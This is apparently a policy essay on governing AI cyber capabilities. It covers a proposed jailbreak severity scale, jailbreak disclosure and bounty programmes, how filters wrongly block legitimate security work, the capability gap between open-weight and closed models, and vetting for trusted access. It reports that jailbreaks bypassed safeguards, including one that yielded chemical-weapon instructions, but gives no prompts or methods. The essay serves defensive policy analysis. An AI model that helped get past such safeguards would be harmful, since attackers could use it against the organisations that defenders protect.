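The reviewer adds up the scores to place the jailbreak at a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. After scoring, the reviewer may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another.

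Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then. The attacker learns of a way into systems that nobody has repaired, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model into doing the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

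The CJS level would have dropped long before most organisations had repaired their systems. Within days of the flaw becoming public, a model that found it would have given attackers no new information, even though they were actively exploiting it. The drop is sensible for a scale that measures what a jailbreak adds, but one can infer little from a low CJS level about how dangerous the underlying flaw is.

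The choice of baseline also favours Anthropic's side of the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic had called Amazon's findings minor because weaker models could reproduce them, and the first axis makes that reasoning a rule. On the public account, Amazon's examples would score at or near 0. Officials had worried about what the same technique might enable on harder targets, but a reviewer could account for that only by testing such targets or by using the discretion to raise the level. A relative baseline also means that if several developers' filters are equally weak, each developer can point to the others' models and rate its own jailbreaks as minor.

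Adding the scores can also hide which technique is more urgent. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4 and count equally. A public technique that works easily on everything but offers little new capability would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 13. A technique that scores 4 for giving an attacker expert-level skill and 3 on everything else would also total 13. Most security teams would want to fix the second one first. The reviewer could raise its level by hand, but a scale that needs frequent corrections is less useful as a common language.

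Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, endorsed the draft in August and asked other developers to join the work. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own system, which rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's proposal brings the idea to a wider group of developers, including OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners in July, but neither scale is binding yet.

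### What the scale for software flaws can teach

Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which practitioners have used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS rates the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021, even though a jailbreak that finds the flaw today would be rated CJS-0.

Practitioners have learned to be wary of how organisations use such scores. A basic CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. Even so, US federal agencies used the scores for years to set repair deadlines. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has now replaced that rule with a method that uses more context. Another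 system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

A jailbreak score also leaves out the context in which a model is deployed. The same technique may be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust the scores for their own deployments, and that most won't, since most never did so with CVSS.

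CVSS has a clear advantage over the jailbreak scales because the companies whose products it rates do not own it. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it through a working group drawn from technology companies, banks, universities and other organisations. The group published a draft of version 4.0 for comment before releasing the final version in November 2023. People who score flaws at work can therefore help change the scoring rules. Software makers often rate flaws in their own products, but the formula is public, so anyone can check the result. The US National Vulnerability Database has often published its own score beside the vendor's, which makes disagreements easy to see.

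### Who writes the rules and settles disputes

Nobody outside the industry has a comparable role in the jailbreak scales. Anthropic drafted CJS with its Glasswing partners and took feedback from the government, while independent researchers and small firms could send comments by e-mail. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of model developers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also plan a new safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. It could give outside practitioners seats, but the companies would decide whether to do so.

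Resilient Cyber recommends moving the work to an existing security organisation, preferably OWASP. OWASP publishes free guidance on software security, and one of its projects is already drafting AIVSS, a scoring system for many kinds of AI flaws. The project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and MIT. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral. But the newsletter is right that practitioners will find it hard to trust a severity score if the company that benefits from a low score also controls the scale.

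Developers currently decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this gives developers a reason to understate the problem, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

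Barton-Cooper and Gleave would probably both gain from a larger role for outsiders, because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. But their proposal is modest, because it leaves the final decision with the developer. Its main effect would be to show the public how often a company overrules its critics. The same arrangement would suit a dispute about false positives, which they do not address.

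### A joint procedure, step by step

A developer and a group of practitioners could build a joint procedure largely from existing parts. The group might have a dozen members, including incident responders, penetration testers, open-source maintainers and someone who looks after security at a school or clinic. The developer would send the staff who investigate misuse.

**1. Practitioners write and label test requests.** Members take requests from their own work and mark which category each belongs in. Linder and colleagues already used experts this way. The new part would be a developer's promise to train and test its filter on the labeled requests. Members should label separately before discussing the requests, so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone. If most responders call a request benign but the developer's investigators have seen it in ten ransomware cases, the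 rule for that request needs work.

Developers and practitioners could agree on error limits for each category of request. For example, they might let the filter block at most 1% of benign requests and 10% of low-risk ones, and miss at most 0.5% of prohibited ones. Separate limits matter because a low average block rate across all users can hide a high rate for malware analysts.

The lower the limit on blocked benign requests, the more test requests the group needs. A filter that blocks 1% of benign requests has about a 5% chance of letting 300 in a row through, so the group needs about 300 benign requests, with none blocked, to be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.5% takes about 600. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which is another reason for practitioners to write them.

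The group may find that no setting meets all its limits. In the invented example of 100,000 requests, neither setting would satisfy a group that wanted to catch 98% of harmful requests and block no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The parties need to agree beforehand on what to do in that case. For example, the developer could use the stricter setting for eight weeks while it improves the filter, but need the group's consent to keep it longer, which would give practitioners a real share in the decision.

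Developers already pay outside firms to look for jailbreaks that get harmful requests past the filter. Practitioners could test for false positives by running a fresh set of legitimate requests through each new version before its release. The developer should not see these requests in advance, because it could then tune the filter to allow them without reducing false positives on other requests.

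**4. Users could appeal refusals (mostly a proposal).** Anthropic already tells users about a fallback and keeps the traffic. But the only advice on its October help page for programme members who are still blocked is to check their permissions, their workspace and whether the task falls within their tier. The page doesn't describe a way to challenge the filter's decision.

Users could report false positives on a short form, giving the block's reference number, the category they think is right, how urgent the work is and whether the fallback model helped. The developer already holds the conversation, so users wouldn't have to send a client's data again. Someone with security experience would answer within a week, or within an hour if a break-in is in progress. An outside expert could hear a second appeal.

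A developer with thousands of blocks a day couldn't review each one, but it could group similar complaints and check a sample from each group. It should also grade blocks by harm, as CJS does for jailbreaks. A block that delays a hospital's response to ransomware is far worse than one that interrupts a student's homework, though each counts as one false positive. Even a fast appeal may come too late for the person who files it. Appeals are useful mainly because each successful one can become a new test request, so that the next responder doesn't meet the same block.

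**5. The developer announces changes (partly existing practice).** Anthropic warned in June that its new classifier would flag more routine coding. Under the joint procedure, the developer would keep a dated public list of changes and give a few weeks' notice before tightening a rule. A serious jailbreak would justify acting first and explaining afterwards. The parties could agree that only jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or above on the severity scale qualify.

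**6. The results become public (partly existing practice).** On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that rates models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. But a malware analyst can't learn from a general index how often a particular filter will interfere with their work. For that, the developer would have to publish error rates for each category, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded.

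### Reporting channels and legal protection

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 is unusually open, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the programme doesn't cover legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

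The bounty programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for chemical, biological and nuclear risks do offer payment, but on much stricter terms. Researchers need the company's approval to take part and its consent to disclose their findings, even after it has fixed the problem. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and dangerous answers should stay secret, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

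Elsewhere, researchers may have no proper channel. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, and argues that a disclosure programme is not suited to the long-term work jailbreaks need. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

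A bounty for false positives would be a cheap experiment. The developer could pay a small sum for a request that its filter repeatedly blocks, if independent practitioners agree that the request is legitimate. It would pay only once for each kind of mistake, to discourage people from submitting many variations.

Testers also need legal protection, because they usually have to break a developer's usage policy to find out whether its filter works. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow the reporting rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not apply to jailbreaks, because many security programmes exclude them. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour, and a way to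 pass each report to everyone affected.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. That centre has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988, often among several affected companies. Developers can still ignore the reports sent through FLARE-AI.

A safe harbour should also cover people who test for false positives. A practitioner who sends 300 borderline requests in an afternoon will look much like an attacker, and an automatic control may restrict the account. The developer could avoid this by registering test accounts in advance. Its lawyers' concerns about written records may be a bigger obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company's written records of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence.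 The same concern could make a company reluctant to keep a log of appeals or publish its error rates.

### Informed attackers and interested members

Detailed public rules could show attackers where a filter is weak. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum has experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before publication, because such documents can create security risks of their own.

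How much an attacker learns from a published rule depends on the kind of rule. Knowing that a filter blocks exploits for unvetted users is little help, because the attacker still can't get one. If a rule accepts a user's stated purpose, an attacker would learn what to claim, so rules based on technical content or verified status are safer to publish. An attacker would learn much more from the labelled requests near the boundary, the exact thresholds and the reason for each block, so developers and practitioners should keep those private. They have to hide the test requests from the developer's training team in any case.

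Developers can share sensitive examples with each other more easily because they already have a channel for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, signatories to a voluntary agreement can exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats specific to advanced AI. Practitioners in a joint group would need similar access under a confidentiality agreement of limited scope. Otherwise, they would be arguing about risks that only the developer could see.

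The second objection is that practitioners may want looser rules because they would profit from them. A penetration-testing company saves labour if a model writes its exploits, and a company that trades in exploits gains even more. But a large security firm that already has vetted access may be content with a strict public filter that holds back its smaller competitors.

Members of the group could declare who pays them, and no single kind of business should hold a majority. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave nobody who knows the work. The labels from the first step provide another check. If only the testing firms label a request harmless, while hospital staff, maintainers and incident responders all want it blocked, the others will have good reason to ask the testing firms why.

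## Do the limits hold attackers back?

Developers and practitioners could agree on which requests are harmful and still disagree about whether blocking them achieves much. The effect of blocking depends on what a refused attacker does next. If an open-weight model gives equally good help, a strict filter slows defenders down and adds little safety. If the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers, are well ahead, the filter denies attackers the extra skill for as long as the lead lasts, and defenders can use that time to patch. The answer may differ between tasks and can change within months.

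### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, and several simulated networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government test, came out the same month. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index of cyber skill, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is dated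 8 December.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
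| AISI, December, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months, so it narrowed and then stayed roughly the same. Meanwhile, the models that anyone can download have become more capable. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved users in June, and by November a freely available model did about as well on those three networks.

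The gap is even smaller on some tasks. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5, which was then about two months old, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). General rankings are a poor substitute for cyber tests because they can overstate or understate the gap in cyber skills. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all subjects since January 2026 at four months, shorter than its cyber figure. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall and four on cyber.

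A lag of a few months matters more when the leading models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the same lag may now mean a larger difference in skill.

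Price gives attackers no reason to return to closed models. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

### The case that filters achieve little

*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a Foreign Policy essay that also appeared on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog in August 2026, calls every attempt at control "futile", including access limits, export controls and filters. It argues that most such measures apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. Uren (2026) made a similar argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Bianco's claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap supports this view only loosely, because he meant the gap in reasoning rather than in tested cyber skill.

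The essay's main example is Aisle, a Czech company that it credits with reproducing Mythos's flaw-finding results using a smaller, cheaper model. Aisle also gave its model a more sophisticated harness, the software that hands a model its tasks and tools and handles its output. A harness can make the task much easier. In a large program, the search is often the hard part, so if the harness picks one suspicious function out of a million lines of code, the model only has to recognise the flaw in it. The essay doesn't specify whether Aisle's model started from whole programs or how many false alarms it raised. Aisle sells this technology, and the claim that its agents outperform Mythos in several tests comes from the company itself, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

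A fair comparison would give both models the same complete program and budget, with no hint about where to look, and would also run them on code without the flaw. But attackers can build harnesses too, and Aisle's result suggests that a skilled group with time to build tools has an alternative to the leading closed models, though a beginner may not.

Evidence from real attacks is stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine ready-made hacking frameworks, designed for authorised testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent,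 but they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Attacks like these don't need the newest closed model. A filter that stops Fable or Astra from scanning for a forgotten password will rarely protect anyone, since a cheap open-weight model can do the same scan. The evidence from resellers is harder to interpret, but their customers pay for hosted models when free ones exist, which suggests that some attackers still find closed models better or more convenient. Resale also weakens account controls more than filters, because the developer sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's, but filters still apply to every request.

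The NCSC's findings cover only attacks that someone noticed. The frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so a quieter attacker with a stronger model could be missing from the findings.

### What the strongest closed models add

The best evidence for a valuable lead comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI says this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. GPT-6.2 Astra's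 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Open-weight models had not caught up with GPT-6 Astra by early December. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, presumably Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so the gap on this kind of task was already three months and growing.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures the capability that OpenAI's filters are meant to restrict. It doesn't show how well those filters work or how far a customer with ordinary access to Astra would get. The test network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, a setup error gave the model a head start.

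Most evidence on how well the filters work comes from the companies that sell the models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference is real, but Anthropic chose the techniques, and a patient, skilled attacker would be a harder test than these simple attempts.

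The lead also varies by task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, they scored 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with Zero Energy. The missing defenders and the setup error may explain part of the difference. These results suggest that filters matter most when they stop a model from running a long attack by itself, and matter less where a new model has barely improved.

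### Whether the head start is long enough

A head start helps only if defenders get repairs onto people's machines before attackers have a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues say that the limited release of Mythos Preview in April let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They also concede that comparable models "have now arrived", which puts the head start at about five months. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, tried a much shorter head start, giving selected security partners access while it withheld the weights for two weeks.

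Repairs have sped up. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet shipped to users of its Firefox browser, into a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost over $100,000. The recent attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired.

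The same approach failed on Google Chrome after similar spending, but in OpenAI's own tests Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The closed models' lead may therefore still have mattered for attacks on Chrome in October. Ament and colleagues warn against relying on this, because better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed.

Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January, and open-weight models will be able to find it unaided in June. The software's maker publishes a repair in February, and a hospital installs it in April. An attacker with an open-weight model could work backwards from the repair within days of its publication, so the hospital would be exposed for most of February and March even though it updated before June. Faster updates would therefore make each month of the closed model's lead more valuable. Ament and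 colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

When open-weight models reached Mythos's level, they gave a rough test of how much the earlier restrictions had mattered. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had based it on GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same threshold without much visible change in the following month. After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software in October, he largely stands by the claim, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

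Lambert's evidence fits both sides. GLM-5.3's release would cause little harm if the danger was always exaggerated, but also if restricting Mythos worked and defenders had repaired many of the worst flaws by August. Telling these apart requires knowing what attackers could have done with software as it was in April, before any repairs.

The NCSC's reports also leave open whether the limits hold attackers back. As of 3 November, its officials had not yet seen attacks exploiting software flaws rise in line with the surge in discoveries of those flaws, but three weeks later the agency described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August and OpenAI released Astra days later, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

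### Moving the filter line with the gap

The size of the gap determines how many of a filter's blocks hold an attacker back. In the earlier invented example, the stricter setting blocked 20 more harmful requests and 9,950 more legitimate ones. If 15 of the 20 attackers could get an equally good answer from an open-weight model, the stricter setting would hold back only five, with nearly 2,000 additional legitimate requests blocked for each attacker held back.

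A developer should make this calculation separately for each kind of task. It could reasonably loosen the rule for finding flaws that freely available models also find. Long attacks on well-secured networks were still worth guarding against closely in December 2026, because the best open-weight model apparently couldn't carry them out. The developer could repeat the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and loosen the rules for the kinds of task that model does equally well. It would have to test each new model, because Anthropic's argument in the Fable 5 dispute, which relied on weaker models, covered only easy examples.

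Developers of closed models have reasons to keep some limits that open-weight models lack. Some attackers keep using closed models even when alternatives exist, as Talos found in the exposed logs it studied, and a filter may still stop the careless ones. Also, if developers matched whatever anyone else released, the least cautious developer would set the standard for everyone.

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no logs for a developer to review. So if an open-weight model can do the task equally well, the developer may learn more by allowing the request and watching the account than by blocking it.

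### Measuring whether filters deter anyone

A refusal rate measures how often a model declined, but not whether the attacker then got the answer elsewhere. A better experiment would run the same attack tasks, with the same budget and harness, on three models: a closed model without its filters, the public version of that model, and the best open-weight model. If, on a task, the unfiltered model succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, the public version in one and the open-weight model in none, the filter would be blocking help that attackers could not get elsewhere. If the open-weight model also succeeded 12 times, the filter would provide no protection on that task. AISI already has the networks for this experiment and has tested both unfiltered closed models and open-weight models.

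Laboratory results would still not show what attackers do in practice. Developers could track known malicious accounts for several weeks after a filter changes to see whether their owners give up, keep trying or disappear. Where the evidence allows, incident responders could record which model an intruder used and how the intruder got access to it. Combining the two sets of records would show whether people who left a closed model later used an open-weight one, and how long the switch took.

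For each serious flaw that a restricted model finds, defenders could also record when users installed the patch, when an open-weight model first found the flaw unaided, and when anyone first exploited it. If most users had the patch before the open-weight model succeeded, the restriction gave defenders useful time. If attackers usually exploited flaws after the patch came out but before users installed it, faster updates would protect more people than a stricter filter.

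Black-market prices are a clue that takes less work to gather. If filters seriously hinder attackers, accounts with looser filters should sell for much more than ordinary ones. Investigators who already monitor illegal resellers could track how this price gap changes each time a developer tightens or loosens its rules.

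## Does vetting admit the right people?

Accounts with looser filters are worth buying or stealing, so a trusted-access programme is only as safe as its vetting. Vetting covers who applicants are, what work they do and how they secure their access. It can fail by admitting someone who later misuses the model or by turning away a defender who needs it.

### What the checks can establish

Vetting is most reliable for facts that leave a record. OpenAI checks individuals through an outside company, Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, bank-style "know your customer" checks, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, and it prefers evidence it can look up in a public register. A developer can learn from these checks that an applicant exists,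 works for the firm she names and has done security work before.

A security tester's record doesn't show what she intends to do now. Someone who has worked honestly for ten years may be short of money or under threat. Her record also doesn't show whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. A developer could ask for written permission before every job, but it would have to read thousands of contracts and contact the clients to catch forgeries. OpenAI instead makes permission a condition of use, so customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test. This gives OpenAI grounds to remove customers who break the rule, but it has to discover the violation first.

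Vetting also goes out of date, because an identity check in August does not show who is using the account in November. OpenAI tried to close this gap by extending its login rules. In July it told every individual member to adopt a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or return to ordinary access (Mitchell, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, 2026). The passkey replaces a password and stays on the security key, so a thief cannot copy it remotely.

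The rule protects little beyond the login. An owner can still sell the account along with the key, and malicious software on the owner's computer can use the account once the owner has logged in. The rule also shuts some people out. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that such keys may be unavailable in some countries and awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision. Enrolling also permanently turns off account recovery by e-mail or text message. The key maker Yubico (2026) extended a special two-key offer for OpenAI customers to ten more countries on the day the rule took effect, which eases but doesn't end the supply problem. The rule still seems worthwhile, since stolen logins are a well-known danger and most security professionals can obtain a key.

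### How much misuse a programme can bear

The invented example of 100,000 security requests shows how much depends on who is in the programme. The stricter filter setting blocked 14,925 of the 99,500 legitimate requests and missed 5 of the 500 harmful ones. Suppose the developer keeps that setting for the public but lifts the filter for verified accounts, which send 60% of the legitimate requests. The filter then applies to only the other 40%, so wrongly blocked requests fall to 5,970.

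If verified accounts send 1% of 500 harmful requests, all 5 get through unfiltered and the filter misses about 5 of the other 495, for a total of about 10. If verified accounts send 10%, 50 get through unfiltered and the filter misses 4 or 5 of the other 450, for a total of 54 or 55.

| Invented example | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter for everyone | 14,925 | 5 |
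| Verified users exempt, sending 1% of harmful requests | 5,970 | About 10 |
| Verified users exempt, sending 10% of harmful requests | 5,970 | About 55 |
| Standard filter for everyone | 4,975 | 25 |

In the good case, the developer removes most of the wrongful blocks but gives five more harmful answers. In the bad case, scrapping the programme and giving everyone the standard filter would reduce both wrongful blocks and harmful answers. The programme becomes the worse option when verified accounts send about 4% of the harmful requests, which is only 20.

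Twenty requests are easy to overlook among nearly 60,000. At 1%, about one verified request in 12,000 is harmful, and at 10% it is one in 1,200. Members could seem almost perfectly honest in both cases. Someone using one stolen account could also send the extra 45 harmful requests in an afternoon, so an average over many quiet months is weak evidence about the next month.

The example is simpler than real programmes, which lift only some of the safeguards and keep logs that let the developer stop an abusive member early. But it also treats all harmful answers as equally bad, when a member with a specialised model could get much more dangerous help than an anonymous user who gets past the public filter.

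Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much misuse comes from vetted accounts. They could report how many accounts they have vetted, how many they closed for misuse or theft, and what share of confirmed harmful requests came from those vetted accounts. They could also pay testers to apply under false identities and publish how many got in. The figures would still miss undetected misuse, but outsiders could at least see whether the known cases were closer to the good case or the bad one.

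### Microsoft's experience with trusted partners

The nearest thing to a track record comes from an older programme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has used it to give selected security firms early details of flaws in its products, so that their tools can recognise attacks as soon as the flaws become public. About 100 firms belonged in 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). They had signed confidentiality agreements and promised not to take part in attacks.

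In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, from the programme for disclosing demonstration code for a flaw. TecnetOne's *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint attacks linked to China* adds that a leak from the programme was suspected in the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange e-mail servers.

The most damaging suspected leak came in July 2025, when attackers compromised more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft had notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. In Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, he says the "likeliest scenario" is that someone in the programme used the information to build the exploits. Microsoft investigated but declined to name a firm.

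MAPP, with 100 members, had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones in 17 years. If Childs is right, a single leak led to hundreds of break-ins, so the number of dishonest members is a poor measure of the harm they can do. The AI programmes also admit far more members than MAPP did.

Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft responded by limiting access for firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they would now get "a more general written description" instead of demonstration code, and only when Microsoft released the fix.

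The Chinese members had passed Microsoft's checks, and most may have kept their promises. Better checks on individual firms would not have solved the problem, because the law could require even an honest firm to hand over what it knew. Microsoft's restriction was unfair to firms that had done nothing wrong, but it let them remain members with access to less information. AI developers could similarly offer an applicant they have doubts about help with malware analysis but not with exploits.

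AI developers also have an advantage in tracing misuse. All MAPP members could receive the same information, which makes a leak hard to trace. A developer with logs can see which account asked for an exploit, although it can't tell who was using it.

### Who the rules leave out

The AI programmes also have country rules. In October 2026 Anthropic said it considers the law where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. OpenAI had announced tighter limits on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" in July. The reasoning is sound given Microsoft's experience, but neither announcement names the countries. A hospital's security team in one of them can't find out whether applying is worthwhile, even though its patients need protection as much as anyone else's.

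Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might pass the capabilities on or use them for something other than defence. The risk is real, since an exploit written to test a ministry's network also works on a foreign one. But these agencies also have networks to defend, and the firms that test them are often highly experienced. Anthropic accepts applications from government teams that test their own systems, but it doesn't say how much military work a private firm can do before Anthropic becomes more cautious. OpenAI, whose customers include NATO, appears more willing to work with military bodies.

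#### Individuals

Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, its lowest tier, which excludes exploit writing and penetration testing. Its help page gives no separate reason for this limit, but the reason may be that the higher tiers have security conditions, which an employer can impose on its staff more credibly than people can impose them on themselves.

In August, individuals could apply for Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for advanced offensive work. By 30 November, OpenAI accepted only organisations to Red, though some individuals kept their access as an exception. Individuals could still apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, if they were at least 18. Blue loosened the filters on GPT-6 Sol and older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest Astra model, so independent researchers could not apply for looser filters on it.

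That is a serious loss, because bug hunters and open-source maintainers often work alone. A company with a weak record can meet conditions that a researcher who has published 50 flaws can't, simply because it is a company. Developers could instead let individuals qualify through their record, then limit them to a few approved targets in an isolated environment that the developer hosts. The developer would then control the device and the network, which it can't trust an individual to secure.

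#### People who cannot share data or prove their identity

Anthropic retains members' traffic to detect misuse, and human reviewers may read what its automatic checks flag. But some security firms have promised their clients that no outside company will keep a copy of their data. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption, which helps established customers more than newcomers. The planned system for storing records in a customer's own cloud would be fairer if small firms could afford it.

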